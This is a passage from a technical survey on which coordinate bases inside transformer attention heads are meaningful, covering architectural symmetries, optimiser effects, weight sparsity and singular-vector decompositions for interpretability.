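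Chen and colleagues hold the gains fixed and mention that changing them might allow more transformations that preserve the scores, and it does allow a few. We can turn a plane by 90 degrees if we also swap its two gains, for both queries and keys. When a plane's gains differ, only multiples of 90 degrees work, so the two axes inside each plane are now canonical up to order and sign. Moving a common scale from a plane's query gains to its key gains also preserves the scores. This rescales the cached keys, so cosine similarity is again arbitrary if we measure it after applying the gains.

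The more unequal the gains are, the more firmly they fix the axes. If all the gains are one, as is usual at the start of training, they rule out none of the rotations that RoPE permits. If two coordinates have nearly equal gain products, mixing them changes the scores only slightly. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) uses the Qwen3-Next form, in which each gain is $1 + \gamma$. Any weight decay on $\gamma$ pulls the gains towards one and weakens the distinction between axes.

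*SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes headwise normalisation, which computes one divisor per head, from layerwise normalisation, which computes one divisor for the queries of all heads together. In the layerwise form, a long query in one head shrinks the queries of all the others and flattens their attention patterns. Each head still has its own softmax, but its pattern also depends on the other heads' weights, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply as it stands.

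QK-Clip, which Kimi's developers introduced in 2025, controls scores without affecting the basis. It rescales the query and key weights during training whenever a score exceeds a threshold, but adds nothing to the layer's formula, so $M$ stays free. Han and colleagues compared it with normalisation in latent-attention models of 400 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The normalised model had a lower training loss and a higher average score on downstream tasks, 46.33 against 44.75. The normalisation acts on the keys after $U_K^h$, so it restricts $M$ but leaves the basis of the latent as free as before.

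### Gates on head outputs

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants of attention with learned gates. Their best variant multiplies each head's result by a gate before the output matrix:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O\,(g_i \odot r_i), \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_G x_i).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the nonlinearity the gate adds between $W_V$ and $W_O$.

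The same nonlinearity removes most of the freedom in $N$. Replace $r$ by $Nr$ and $W_O$ by $W_O N^{-1}$. If $W_O$ has full rank, the output stays the same only if

$$N^{-1}\, \mathrm{diag}(g)\, N = \mathrm{diag}(g)$$

for every gate vector $g$ that occurs. When the gates vary independently, $N$ has to commute with every diagonal matrix and must therefore be diagonal itself. We can multiply each value coordinate by a nonzero number and divide the matching column of $W_O$ by it. We can also renumber the coordinates if we reorder the rows of $W_G$ to match. Two coordinates with identical gates can still mix, much like two heads with identical attention patterns.

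Rotating a result before gating it can change the output, even if we undo the rotation afterwards. The gates $(0.9, 0.1)$ turn the result $(2, 0)$ into $(1.8, 0)$. If we rotate the result by 45 degrees, apply the same gates and rotate back, we get $(1, -0.8)$.

A single gate for the whole head is a scalar, which commutes with every matrix, so it leaves all of $N$ free. It does change how much the head writes at each position, so an analyst should read the attention pattern together with the gate.

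These results about $N$ are derivations, but work on compression has encountered the same problem. *BasisKV* (2026) normally merges its compressed values with the output matrix, but has to treat the two separately when each coordinate has its own gate. Bento and Seabra discuss a similar product in gated MLP layers, and point out that rotating two vectors and then multiplying them coordinate by coordinate is not the same as rotating their product.

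Qiu and colleagues also placed gates elsewhere in the layer. They trained models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. The table below lists their perplexities, and its last column follows from the argument above.

| Gate | Perplexity | Axes the gate fixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | none |
| Head results, one gate per coordinate | 5.761 | values |
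| Head results, one gate per head | 5.792 | none |
| Values, one gate per coordinate | 5.820 | values |
| Keys, one gate per coordinate | 6.016 | queries and keys |
| Queries, one gate per coordinate | 5.981 | queries and keys |
| Layer output, one gate per coordinate | 6.017 | residual stream |

One gate per head achieves almost nine tenths of the best improvement. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on fixing the value axes, and model designers can choose either kind of gate at little cost in quality. The choice matters much more to an analyst. With a gate per coordinate, a head no longer has a single value-output matrix but a family of them:

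$$W_{OV}(x_i) = \sum_c g_{i,c}\, w_c u_c^\top,$$

where $w_c$ is column $c$ of $W_O$ and $u_c^\top$ is row $c$ of $W_V$. Rescaling a coordinate cancels in each product $w_c u_c^\top$, so these rank-one matrices are canonical, up to their order.

Trinity Large and the model in *Motif 3* (2026) use one gate per coordinate, and the *Motif 3* model computes its gates from a normalised query latent. ZGCM-1 also uses one gate per coordinate in the 27 of its 32 layers that attend only to the last 128 tokens. *SlimQwen* (2026) uses one gate per head. Qwen3.8, from August 2026, and Kimi K3 also have gated attention layers, and anyone interpreting their value coordinates should first check which kind of gate they use.

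In a model with a gate per coordinate, "coordinate 17 of this head's values" refers to the same thing in every equivalent set of weights, though its number and scale can differ. The coordinate may still respond to a mixture of unrelated things, as MLP neurons often do. A feature can lie along a diagonal of the value space and pass through several gates at once. Similarly, a head can still match features along diagonals despite the gains in query-key normalisation.

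Models often combine these changes, and the restrictions then add up. If Trinity Large normalises each head separately, with gains that all differ, the queries and keys in each group of heads can change only by sign flips. The local layers, which use RoPE, allow one flip per plane, and the global layers, which have no positional encoding, allow one per coordinate. In both, the values can still be rescaled, with one scale per coordinate shared by the heads in a group.

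The table below lists the effect of each change by itself, with the gains held fixed. It omits renumbering and the overall scalings that normalisation cancels.

| Variant | Remaining query-key freedom | Remaining value-output freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Standard heads | any invertible $M$ per head | any invertible $N$ per head |
| RoPE | one angle and one scale per plane | any $N$ per head |
| Grouped-query attention | one $M$ per group | one $N$ per group |
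| Latent attention | any $M$ per head for content; one angle and one scale per shared rotary plane; any $L$ for the latent | any $N$ per head; the same $L$ |
| Latent attention, normalised latent | as above, but $L$ only a rotation or reflection | as above, with the same limit on $L$ |
| Query-key normalisation, no gains | rotations and reflections | any $N$ per head |
| Query-key normalisation, distinct gains | one sign flip per coordinate | any $N$ per head |
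| The same with RoPE | one sign flip per plane | any $N$ per head |
| Output gate per coordinate | any $M$ per head | one scale per coordinate |
| Output gate per head | any $M$ per head | any $N$ per head |

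## Whether training lines features up with coordinates the architecture leaves free

Weights related by a symmetry compute the same function, but training may still reach some of them more often than others. If training usually aligned features with single coordinates of a head, an analyst could interpret those coordinates in practice, even though the function doesn't require that alignment.

### Gradient descent and Adam

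Plain gradient descent can't have such a preference. Rotate a head's query and key weights by a matrix $R$ before training begins. The loss is the same as before, so its gradient $G$ rotates along with the weights, and after a step of size $\eta$

$$RW - \eta RG = R\,(W - \eta G).$$

The rotated run therefore stays an exact rotated copy of the original. Language models usually start from independent Gaussian weights, and rotation doesn't change their distribution. Gradient descent is then as likely to end at one solution as at any rotated version of it, so features can line up with the stored axes only by chance. The argument doesn't extend to stretches and shears, because multiplying the weights by $M$ multiplies the gradient by $M^{-\top}$, and the two match only when $M$ is a rotation or reflection.

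Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of this average. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient. If two weights in the same column of $W_K$ have gradient $(3, 4)$, gradient descent moves them in proportion to $(3, 4)$, and Adam in proportion to $(1, 1)$. If the axes are rotated so that the gradient becomes $(5, 0)$, Adam moves the weights along $(1, 0)$, which is $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the old axes. Adam runs in the two sets of axes therefore start from the same function but reach different ones after a single step.

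The precedent comes from the residual stream, where Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found extreme values in a few coordinates, even though the architecture leaves the choice of coordinates free. They suspected that the Adam optimizer was the cause. When Elhage and colleagues put a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates in which the layers computed.

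Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys inside each head. For comparison, Singh also trained pairs that differed by a random perturbation of about $10^{-7}$. Under Adam, the two models in a rotated pair diverged at the first step, by about four orders of magnitude more than those in a perturbed pair. They stayed together under gradient descent and under a version of Adam with one shared step size instead of one per weight. By the end of training with Adam, the query-key matrices of the rotated pairs differed by 56% of their size.

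$W_{QK}$ does not depend on the choice of query-key basis, so the difference between the two Adam runs' $W_{QK}$ matrices means they had learned different functions. Their early divergence is clearer evidence than the later differences, because small differences between two runs can also grow over many steps for other reasons.

Singh isolated the cause with a simpler task, in which nine optimisers had to recover a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 as a product of two factors, from measurements that infinitely many other matrices also fit. The four optimisers that treat all rotations alike had relative errors of at most 0.313, and the five that work coordinate by coordinate had errors of at least 0.337. Gradually replacing Adam's separate step sizes with a shared one cut its error from 0.570 to 0.201. But treating all rotations alike doesn't guarantee a low error, since another method of that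 kind that Singh built did worse than Adam, at 0.61.

These experiments show that Adam's results depend on the stored axes, but not that features line up with them. Adam also works the same way when the axes are reordered or their signs are flipped, so any alignment it produces could put the same feature on coordinate 3 in one run and coordinate 40 in the next.

The choice of optimiser affects how seriously to take the possibility. Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces each update matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* points out that this operation commutes with rotations inside a head. The argument for gradient descent therefore applies to Muon too, and an analyst has less reason to expect meaningful axes in a head trained with it. (In Singh's experiment the Muon twins did separate late in training, but only as much as the perturbed twins.)

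Designers can also build in a preferred direction. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, add query and value biases that they sample anew for each batch and never train. The query bias gives more attention to tokens whose keys point along it, regardless of the query. In models with 124 million parameters, the change narrowed, and sometimes closed, the gap between simple optimisers and adaptive ones that use more memory. Individual heads also used the direction to amplify meaningful classes of tokens. The query bias picks out only one direction in the key space, and the remaining axes can still rotate around it.

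### What weight decay settles

Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every step, which amounts to a penalty on the sum of their squares. For a head's queries and keys, the penalty is proportional to

$$\|W_Q\|^2 + \|W_K\|^2.$$

Rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change the sum of their squared weights, but rescaling one against the other can. If the key weights have norm 4 and the query weights have norm 1, the sum is 16 + 1 = 17. Halving the keys and doubling the queries preserves every attention score but lowers the sum to 4 + 4 = 8.

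To find the minimum for a fixed $W_{QK}$, apply the transform $M = I + \varepsilon S$, with small $\varepsilon$ and any matrix $S$. To first order, the penalty changes by

$$2\varepsilon\, \mathrm{tr}\!\left[ S \left( W_K W_K^\top - W_Q W_Q^\top \right) \right].$$

At the minimum this must be zero for every $S$, which requires

$$W_K W_K^\top = W_Q W_Q^\top.$$

Another transform $M$ preserves the balance only if $PCP = C$, where $C$ is this common matrix and $P = M^\top M$. If $C$ has full rank, the only positive definite solution is $P = I$, so $M$ must be a rotation or a reflection. The same calculation for values and outputs gives $W_V W_V^\top = W_O^\top W_O$. In a head with rotary encoding, weight decay fixes the relative scale of queries and keys in each plane but does not fix the angle within the plane.

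Training usually starts near this balance, because wide random matrices with equal variances give nearly equal products $W_Q W_Q^\top$ and $W_K W_K^\top$. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves any imbalance, and adding weight decay makes it shrink exponentially. Adam doesn't preserve the imbalance, so a model trained with Adam may be only approximately balanced.

Stretches and shears can change the angle between two keys to almost any value. In a balanced head, that angle has a definite value, apart from shifts shared by all keys, so cosine similarity is less arbitrary in practice than the symmetries alone suggest. It still depends on the training recipe, since someone could unbalance the weights afterwards without changing any output. Weight decay doesn't single out individual coordinates, because it leaves rotations free.

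### Large values in queries and keys

Trained models contain a few unusually large query and key coordinates. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, measured the size of each coordinate over all tokens of a text and called a coordinate massive if it was more than five times the average for its head. In Llama 2 7B, massive values appeared at similar coordinate positions in many heads. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral and other models with RoPE had the same pattern in queries and keys, starting from the first layer. Value vectors had no regular pattern in any of these models. GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba, which don't use RoPE, lacked the pattern in queries and keys too.

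Jin and colleagues tested what these coordinates do by replacing the largest ones with an average value while the model read its prompt. The table lists percent accuracy before and after.

| Model | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Finding a passkey in a short text | Facts about cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3 → 15.1 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 100 → 2 | 99.7 → 76.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 → 4.0 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 100 → 9 | 99.4 → 88.2 |
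| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.6 → 16.1 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 100 → 9 | 97.7 → 81.5 |

Replacing other coordinates changed accuracy by less than three points. Jin and colleagues conclude that the massive values matter more for understanding information in the prompt than for recalling facts from training.

The collapse is real, but its explanation is less certain. Guessing whether a film review is positive or negative would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 1.8% means the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. On the same reviews, Llama 3's output became highly repetitive. The control was also mild, because it replaced the smallest coordinates, which contribute little to any score. A fairer control would remove an equally large part of the queries and keys along another direction.

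Jin and colleagues cite three groups working on KV cache compression who had already found these large coordinates in queries and keys but not in value vectors. Low-precision storage rounds numbers to a grid, and the largest number determines the spacing. With 16 levels between −100 and 100, the spacing is about 13, so coordinates of size 1 and 2 become indistinguishable. If the same key coordinate is large for every token, giving each coordinate its own grid preserves the precision of the others. Large values matter outside the KV cache too. On Llama 3 8B, Jin and colleagues found that two compression methods that account for them, AWQ and SmoothQuant, kept accuracy high, while GPTQ, which doesn't, reduced accuracy on mathematics to about 75% of the original.

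RoPE explains most of this pattern, so it does not prove that training favours single coordinates. The massive values lie in the slowly rotating planes, where Barbero and colleagues had also found the longest queries and keys. Every head has the same planes in the same order, so heads with large values in the slow planes have them at similar coordinate numbers. The values also form two clusters, one in each half of the head, as one would expect from implementations that pair coordinates across the two halves. The large values are therefore tied to planes, which the architecture already fixes, rather than to one axis within a plane. Jin and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern before and after applying the rotation, so the learned weights produce it.

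The missing pattern in GPT-2 and OPT fits this account, but it doesn't show that their coordinates are arbitrary in practice. Without shared planes, each head could line features up with different coordinates, and a plot across heads would look disorganised. Elhage and colleagues used a better test on the residual stream. They computed the kurtosis of each vector's coordinates, which measures how heavy the tails of their distribution are. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and they argue that features in random directions would give the same value. The residual stream's kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation of the activations brought it almost exactly to 3. The same comparison inside each head would show whether its queries, keys or values favour the stored axes.

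Experiments on compression offer only indirect evidence about values. Bento and Seabra learned rotations that reduce extreme coordinates, and the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights fell from 11.16 to 5.45 on one passage of 2,048 tokens. The stored axes were clearly worse for rounding than the learned ones. But Bento and Seabra rotated head values and MLP activations together, and MLP activations already have a privileged basis, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the values.

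### Aligning separately trained layers

Averaging the weights of two training runs should work reasonably well if both put the same features on the same coordinates, but should fail if the coordinates differ and nobody aligns them first. For example, flipping the sign of every query and key weight in a head doesn't change the function it computes. But if the original head is averaged with the flipped copy, the resulting query and key weights are all zero, so the averaged head attends equally to every token.

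Tran and colleagues measured this effect with the retrained first attention layers described earlier. They interpolated linearly between two sets of weights and recorded the loss barrier, the most that the loss along the path exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at its two ends. They used two image datasets and two text datasets, with and without RoPE.

| Alignment before averaging | Loss barrier, as a share of the unaligned barrier |
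|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Matching heads | 62–91% |
| Matching heads, then rotating inside each | 10–16% |
| The same, then refining with every permitted transform | 7–12% |

Matching heads alone left most of the barrier, but aligning the coordinates inside the matched heads removed most of what remained. Training had therefore produced similar heads in different coordinates across runs, as the symmetries allow. Most of the reduction from alignment came from rotations. Adding stretches and shears helped only a little, as we would expect if the weights were already close to balanced.

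Training might still line features up with the axes but assign them in a different order each time, since Adam works the same way whatever their order or sign. Matching heads would also fail in that case, and a rotation would fix the mismatch. Allowing only reorderings and sign flips inside each head would distinguish the two explanations. If those removed as much of the barrier as free rotations do, the axes would have some meaning.

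The success also depended on freezing the rest of the network, so that every retrained layer read from and wrote to the same residual stream. When Tran and colleagues retrained whole models, they found low barriers only on small datasets. On ImageNet, WikiText-103, Enwik8 and the One Billion Word benchmark, the barriers remained despite many attempts with different head pairings and random seeds. They could not tell whether a good alignment didn't exist or their method had missed it.

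For at least some large models, barriers had stayed high because of the alignment method. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* also allowed the residual stream to rotate, and used gradient descent to find the transforms that minimized the loss between the two models. For two independently trained Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the barrier was 6.28 without alignment, 6.04 after matching the weights directly, and 0.18 after learning the transforms. At one billion parameters, it fell from 4.60 to 0.23. The transforms don't change either model's function, so the low barriers show that the two solutions were already close when expressed in suitable coordinates. The result doesn't hold for every model, since OLMo-7B kept a much higher barrier.

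Removing one kind of transform at a time showed that the coordinates mattered only in the value-output spaces of the small Pythia model, but in both the value-output and query-key spaces of an image transformer. In the Pythia model, the barrier rose from 0.18 to 0.37 without the value-output transforms and didn't change without the query-key transforms. In the image transformer, it rose from 0.82 to 1.17 without the value-output transforms and to 0.97 without the query-key transforms.

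### Models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also design training to make single coordinates meaningful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every optimiser step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

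This constraint rules out most rotations. Suppose two rows of $W_K$ are $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, which have two nonzero weights in total. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0, 0.71, 0)$ and $(-0.71, 0, 0.71, 0)$, which have four. The rotated head computes the same function but uses twice as much of the limit on nonzero weights. Reordering or rescaling coordinates adds no nonzero weights, so the head can still do either freely, while more general mixing of coordinates takes up more of the limit.

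In the models of Gao and colleagues, the preferred axes of the heads come from the architecture as well as from sparse weights. A function called AbsTopK keeps only the largest coordinates of the queries, keys and values, usually a quarter of them, and sets the rest to zero. Which coordinates are largest depends on the axes, so AbsTopK doesn't commute with most rotations.

Gao and colleagues could then use single query, key and value channels as parts of a circuit, the subnetwork that performs a particular task. In one task, the model must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer produces one signal for the presence of an opening quote and another for whether it is single or double. A head in a later layer reads the first signal into key channel 1 and the second into value channel 0. The last token has a constant positive query, so it attends to the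 opening quote and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, uses four query or key channels and three value channels across two heads.

Across 20 such tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar loss. Part of this gap may come from the choice of coordinates. Gao and colleagues pruned both kinds of model channel by channel, but a dense head's channels are arbitrary, and some rotation of them might give a smaller circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models. A lower fraction is expected in dense attention layers, since a rotation inside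 a head changes nearly every weight in its matrices.

A preferred basis still doesn't guarantee one meaning per channel. In the more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also served other functions. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues then trained sparse models alongside a dense one, connecting their residual streams with linear maps called bridges. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and mapped the change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. The bridges link residual streams, not the insides of heads, so they don't assign meanings to the dense model's individual query, key or value coordinates.

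## Singular vectors as a natural basis inside a head

The stored coordinates of a standard head are a poor guide to what it computes, but its matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the same in every equivalent set of weights. Directions computed from these two matrices alone therefore don't depend on the choice of basis inside the head. The usual way to compute such directions is the singular value decomposition (SVD).

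### Paired directions

The SVD writes the query-key matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_\text{head}} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

The vectors $u_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are never negative and come in decreasing order. The score of a pair of tokens splits in the same way:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

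Each term multiplies the receiving token's component along $u_k$ by the other token's component along $v_k$. A head with 64 coordinates has at most 64 such terms. In $W_{OV}$, $v_k$ is a direction the head reads from a token it attends to, and $u_k$ is the corresponding direction it writes.

Flipping the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together changes nothing, so each pair is unique only up to sign. If two singular values are equal, we can also rotate their two pairs together by any angle. Nearly equal values make the directions unstable. The matrices

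$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

both differ from a diagonal matrix by the same small amount. This amount turns the singular vectors of the first by 0.3 degrees and those of the second by 32 degrees. An analyst should therefore treat a cluster of similar singular values as one subspace.

We can store a head in these coordinates by giving $W_Q$ the rows $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\, u_k^\top$ and $W_K$ the rows $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\, v_k^\top$. The weights are then balanced, meaning that $W_Q W_Q^\top = W_K W_K^\top$, which is the condition weight decay favours. Every other balanced version of the head is a rotation of this one, and the SVD gives the rotation that makes $W_Q W_Q^\top$ diagonal.

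### What the choice assumes

A matrix of rank 64 has many other splits into 64 rank-one pieces. The SVD selects the one with perpendicular directions on both sides, which is a problem if the head's features aren't perpendicular. Take two features with the directions $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a head that matches each feature with itself:

$$W_{QK} = a_1 a_1^\top + a_2 a_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

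The matrix has singular vectors $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, -0.89)$, with singular values 1.6 and 0.4. The first points along the sum of the two features and the second along their difference. The matrix determines both vectors uniquely up to sign, but neither vector is one of the features.

"Perpendicular" and "length one" also depend on how length is measured in the residual stream. In a model without normalisation, the stream can be stretched without changing the model's function, but stretching changes the singular vectors. Normalisation still allows rotations, which only turn the singular vectors along with the stream. Many models also have learned gains that rescale each coordinate just before the head reads it. Doubling a gain and halving the matching columns of the weight matrices leaves the function the same but changes $W_{QK}$, so an analyst has to multiply the gains into the weights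 before taking the SVD.

Another reasonable way to measure length is to whiten the stream first, which means rescaling it so that its vectors vary equally in every direction on typical text. The singular values would then rank directions by how much they move the scores on that text, and the directions themselves would generally change too.

The singular vectors also depend on how we handle biases. A common method appends a constant 1 to every residual vector and puts the biases into an enlarged $W_{QK}$. The singular vectors of the enlarged matrix depend on the key bias. In a head without rotary encoding, the softmax cancels that bias, so two equivalent heads can get different singular vectors. The singular vectors also change with the size of the constant, since we could append 10 instead and divide the biases by 10. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*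 avoids this by adding a fixed offset to the token vectors, which leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged.

### From word lists to circuits

Analysts first used singular vectors on value-output matrices. In 2022, researchers took the directions that GPT-2 medium's heads write and listed the words whose vectors were closest to each one. Many lists had a clear theme, such as recordings or social media, while lists from random matrices had none. The method worked less well on query-key matrices.

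In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used the SVD to find which heads pass information to each other. They studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found "mover" heads that copy a name to the output and "inhibition" heads that stop the mover heads from copying the repeated name.

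A composition score measures how strongly one head's output matrix feeds a later head's input matrix. For whole matrices, the score was mostly noise, and heads known to interact often scored no higher than random pairs. When Merullo and colleagues scored the singular components one at a time, a single component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Deleting the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head usually lowered the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 percent. In head 8.10, scaling one component up or down switched the mover head between the first and second names in the sentence, regardless of what the names were. Merullo and colleagues found such components feeding later heads' queries and values, but not their keys.

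Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied the SVD to every attention and MLP matrix of GPT-2 small. They gave each singular direction a learned weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to keep the model's predictions while using as few directions as possible.

| Task | Directions kept | Exact match with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.77 |
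| Choosing a later number | 4.8% | 0.33 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.86 |

The selected directions reproduced the model much better than directions chosen by largest singular value or at random. In head 9.6, one direction separated names from action words, another responded to names in general, and the top direction picked out the first token of the text. The low match on the number task shows that a small set isn't always enough. The comparisons are only between sets of singular directions, so they don't test whether another basis would need fewer. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to separate functions.

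### Why singular vectors might match features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked for such a justification. They started with a small model whose features they could observe directly. It has 20 features, each with a direction in a 10-dimensional space, and a token is the sum of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. One part of the model has to recover these strengths from the token. An attention head has to attend to tokens with one particular feature when the receiving token has another. The model learns the feature directions and the head's weights together.

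Without the head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. When the model included a head that had to match feature 0 in the query token with feature 1 in the key token, $W_{QK}$ developed one large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector lined up with feature 0 and the right one with feature 1. Both features became perpendicular to all the other features.

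The result held for 100 features in 50 dimensions, where the head had to match 20 pairs of features. During training on a smaller task with four pairs, the first singular vector turned towards its feature at around step 1,500. The second settled by about step 4,000, and its feature then abruptly became perpendicular to the first. Franco and colleagues suggest that the singular vectors turn to improve attention, while the features spread out so that the model can distinguish them. Every pair in these runs had a different target strength. If the strengths were equal, the singular values would tend to coincide, and the SVD would no longer isolate individual features.

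Their main theorem concerns a head that has to match one query feature $a_1$ with one key feature $b_1$. Let $C_a = \sum_i a_i a_i^\top$ collect all the features that can occur in query tokens, and let $C_b$ do the same for keys. After training,

$$W_{QK} \propto (C_a^{-1} a_1)(C_b^{-1} b_1)^\top.$$

The matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are the two features after whitening. For the features $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, $C_a^{-1} a_1$ is $(1, -0.75)$, which is perpendicular to the second feature and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first. In general, the singular vector is a detector for its feature, tilted away from features that might be confused with it. Multiplying by $C_a$ removes the tilt and recovers $(1, 0)$. If the features fill the space evenly, $C_a$ is a multiple of the identity and there is no tilt.

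This summary leaves out an assumption in the formal proof, which defines the target attention through a head that already has the whitened matrix, then proves that training recovers only that matrix. The theorem therefore doesn't derive the formula from the task alone. The formula is still a sensible target, because it is the least-squares solution when there are more features than dimensions and no head can match the pair perfectly.

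A second theorem bounds the tilt when the features fill the space almost evenly. Its measure of unevenness is zero for perfectly even features, and the bound rules out a right angle only if the measure is below about 0.11 on both sides. Franco and colleagues estimated the measure for GPT-2 small from the 24,576 directions of a sparse autoencoder in each layer. The values were between 10 and 55, so the bound places no limit on the tilt in that model.

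They tested this range by experiment instead. They fixed 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them all along one random direction, and trained only the head. Even near GPT-2's highest values, the mean cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. Undoing the whitening raised this similarity considerably.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions a random direction already has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the nearest of ten perpendicular axes. The stretching also pushes the features together. At an unevenness of 50, a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.92 with the stretched direction, so one singular vector near that direction would match nearly all of them well. A fairer measure would require each feature to have its own singular vector. Franco and colleagues suggest that some singular vectors in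 real models may follow such overrepresented directions rather than single features.

### Sparse scores in trained models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and each feature has its own singular pair, then only a few terms of the score should be large. Franco and Crovella had already reported this for GPT-2 small in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024). They found that 20 or fewer of a head's 64 terms usually accounted for a score, and often two or three did.

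The softmax responds only to differences between scores, so the 2026 test uses relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. If $\bar x$ is the average of the other tokens' vectors, its terms are

$$c_k = \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)\big(v_k \cdot (x_j - \bar x)\big).$$

Franco and colleagues measured sparsity as the square of the mean of $|c_k|$ divided by the mean of $c_k^2$. This ratio equals 1 if all terms have the same size and $1/64$ if only one of 64 is nonzero.

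They applied it to checkpoints of Pythia-160M, using twelve heads that earlier work had identified as part of the circuit and one prompt, in which Simon gives a basketball to Andrew. The terms became much sparser over training. By the end, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to rebuild the relative attention. In GPT-2, the average number over 128 prompts was also small for most heads.

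The count alone can mislead because it measures only how many of the largest positive terms are needed to reach the total. If 33 terms were $+1$ and 31 were $-1$, the total would be 2, and two terms would be enough to reach it even though all 64 were equal in magnitude. The sparsity measure would be 1 in that case, so it is better evidence.

A low value doesn't prove alignment either, since each term is a product and products of random numbers vary a lot in size. Franco and colleagues therefore rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values. Sparsity then no longer increased over training, so the singular values alone can't explain the increase, and the directions in the trained head must align with the tokens.

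However, the rotated vectors make up a different matrix, with different attention scores. To choose a basis, we would also want to split the same $W_{QK}$ in other ways, such as along the rotated axes of a balanced head, and compare their sparsity. If many of those splits were equally sparse, the SVD would be one convenient choice among several.

Some of the largest terms in Pythia's attention scores came from the smallest singular values. A singular value measures a head's response to a unit vector, but the residual stream can have much larger components in some directions than in others, so a large component can dominate the score even if the head responds to it weakly. The whitening theorem predicts weak responses in the directions where these components are large. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) found a similar pattern in the weight matrices of pretrained transformers. Both the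 largest and the smallest singular values differed from those of random matrices, and their singular vectors overlapped with the main directions of the activations. Keeping only a head's top singular vectors may therefore discard the ones it uses.

Franco and colleagues answer the objection that they never observed features in a real model by citing other studies in which SVD directions were interpretable and affected the model's behaviour. Merullo and colleagues' interventions are good evidence of that kind for a few components of a few heads, but we can't infer from them how many of a model's other singular vectors correspond to anything.

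### More features than dimensions

A head with 64 coordinates has at most 64 singular pairs but may have to match more features than that. Franco and colleagues gave between five and ten feature pairs, of decreasing importance, to a head of width five. The most important pairs each kept their own singular vector, while the least important all shared the one with the smallest singular value. The head could no longer separate those pairs, so a query feature from one could match a key feature from another.

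Lee and colleagues trained heads of width 8 and 16 to retrieve a token by two hidden variables, each with several independent components. The head handled the components separately when it had room for all of them, but otherwise components of the two variables interfered across the table of query-key interactions. Whether extra features crowd into the last singular vector or spread over many may depend on how much the features differ in importance, but nobody has measured this in a language model.

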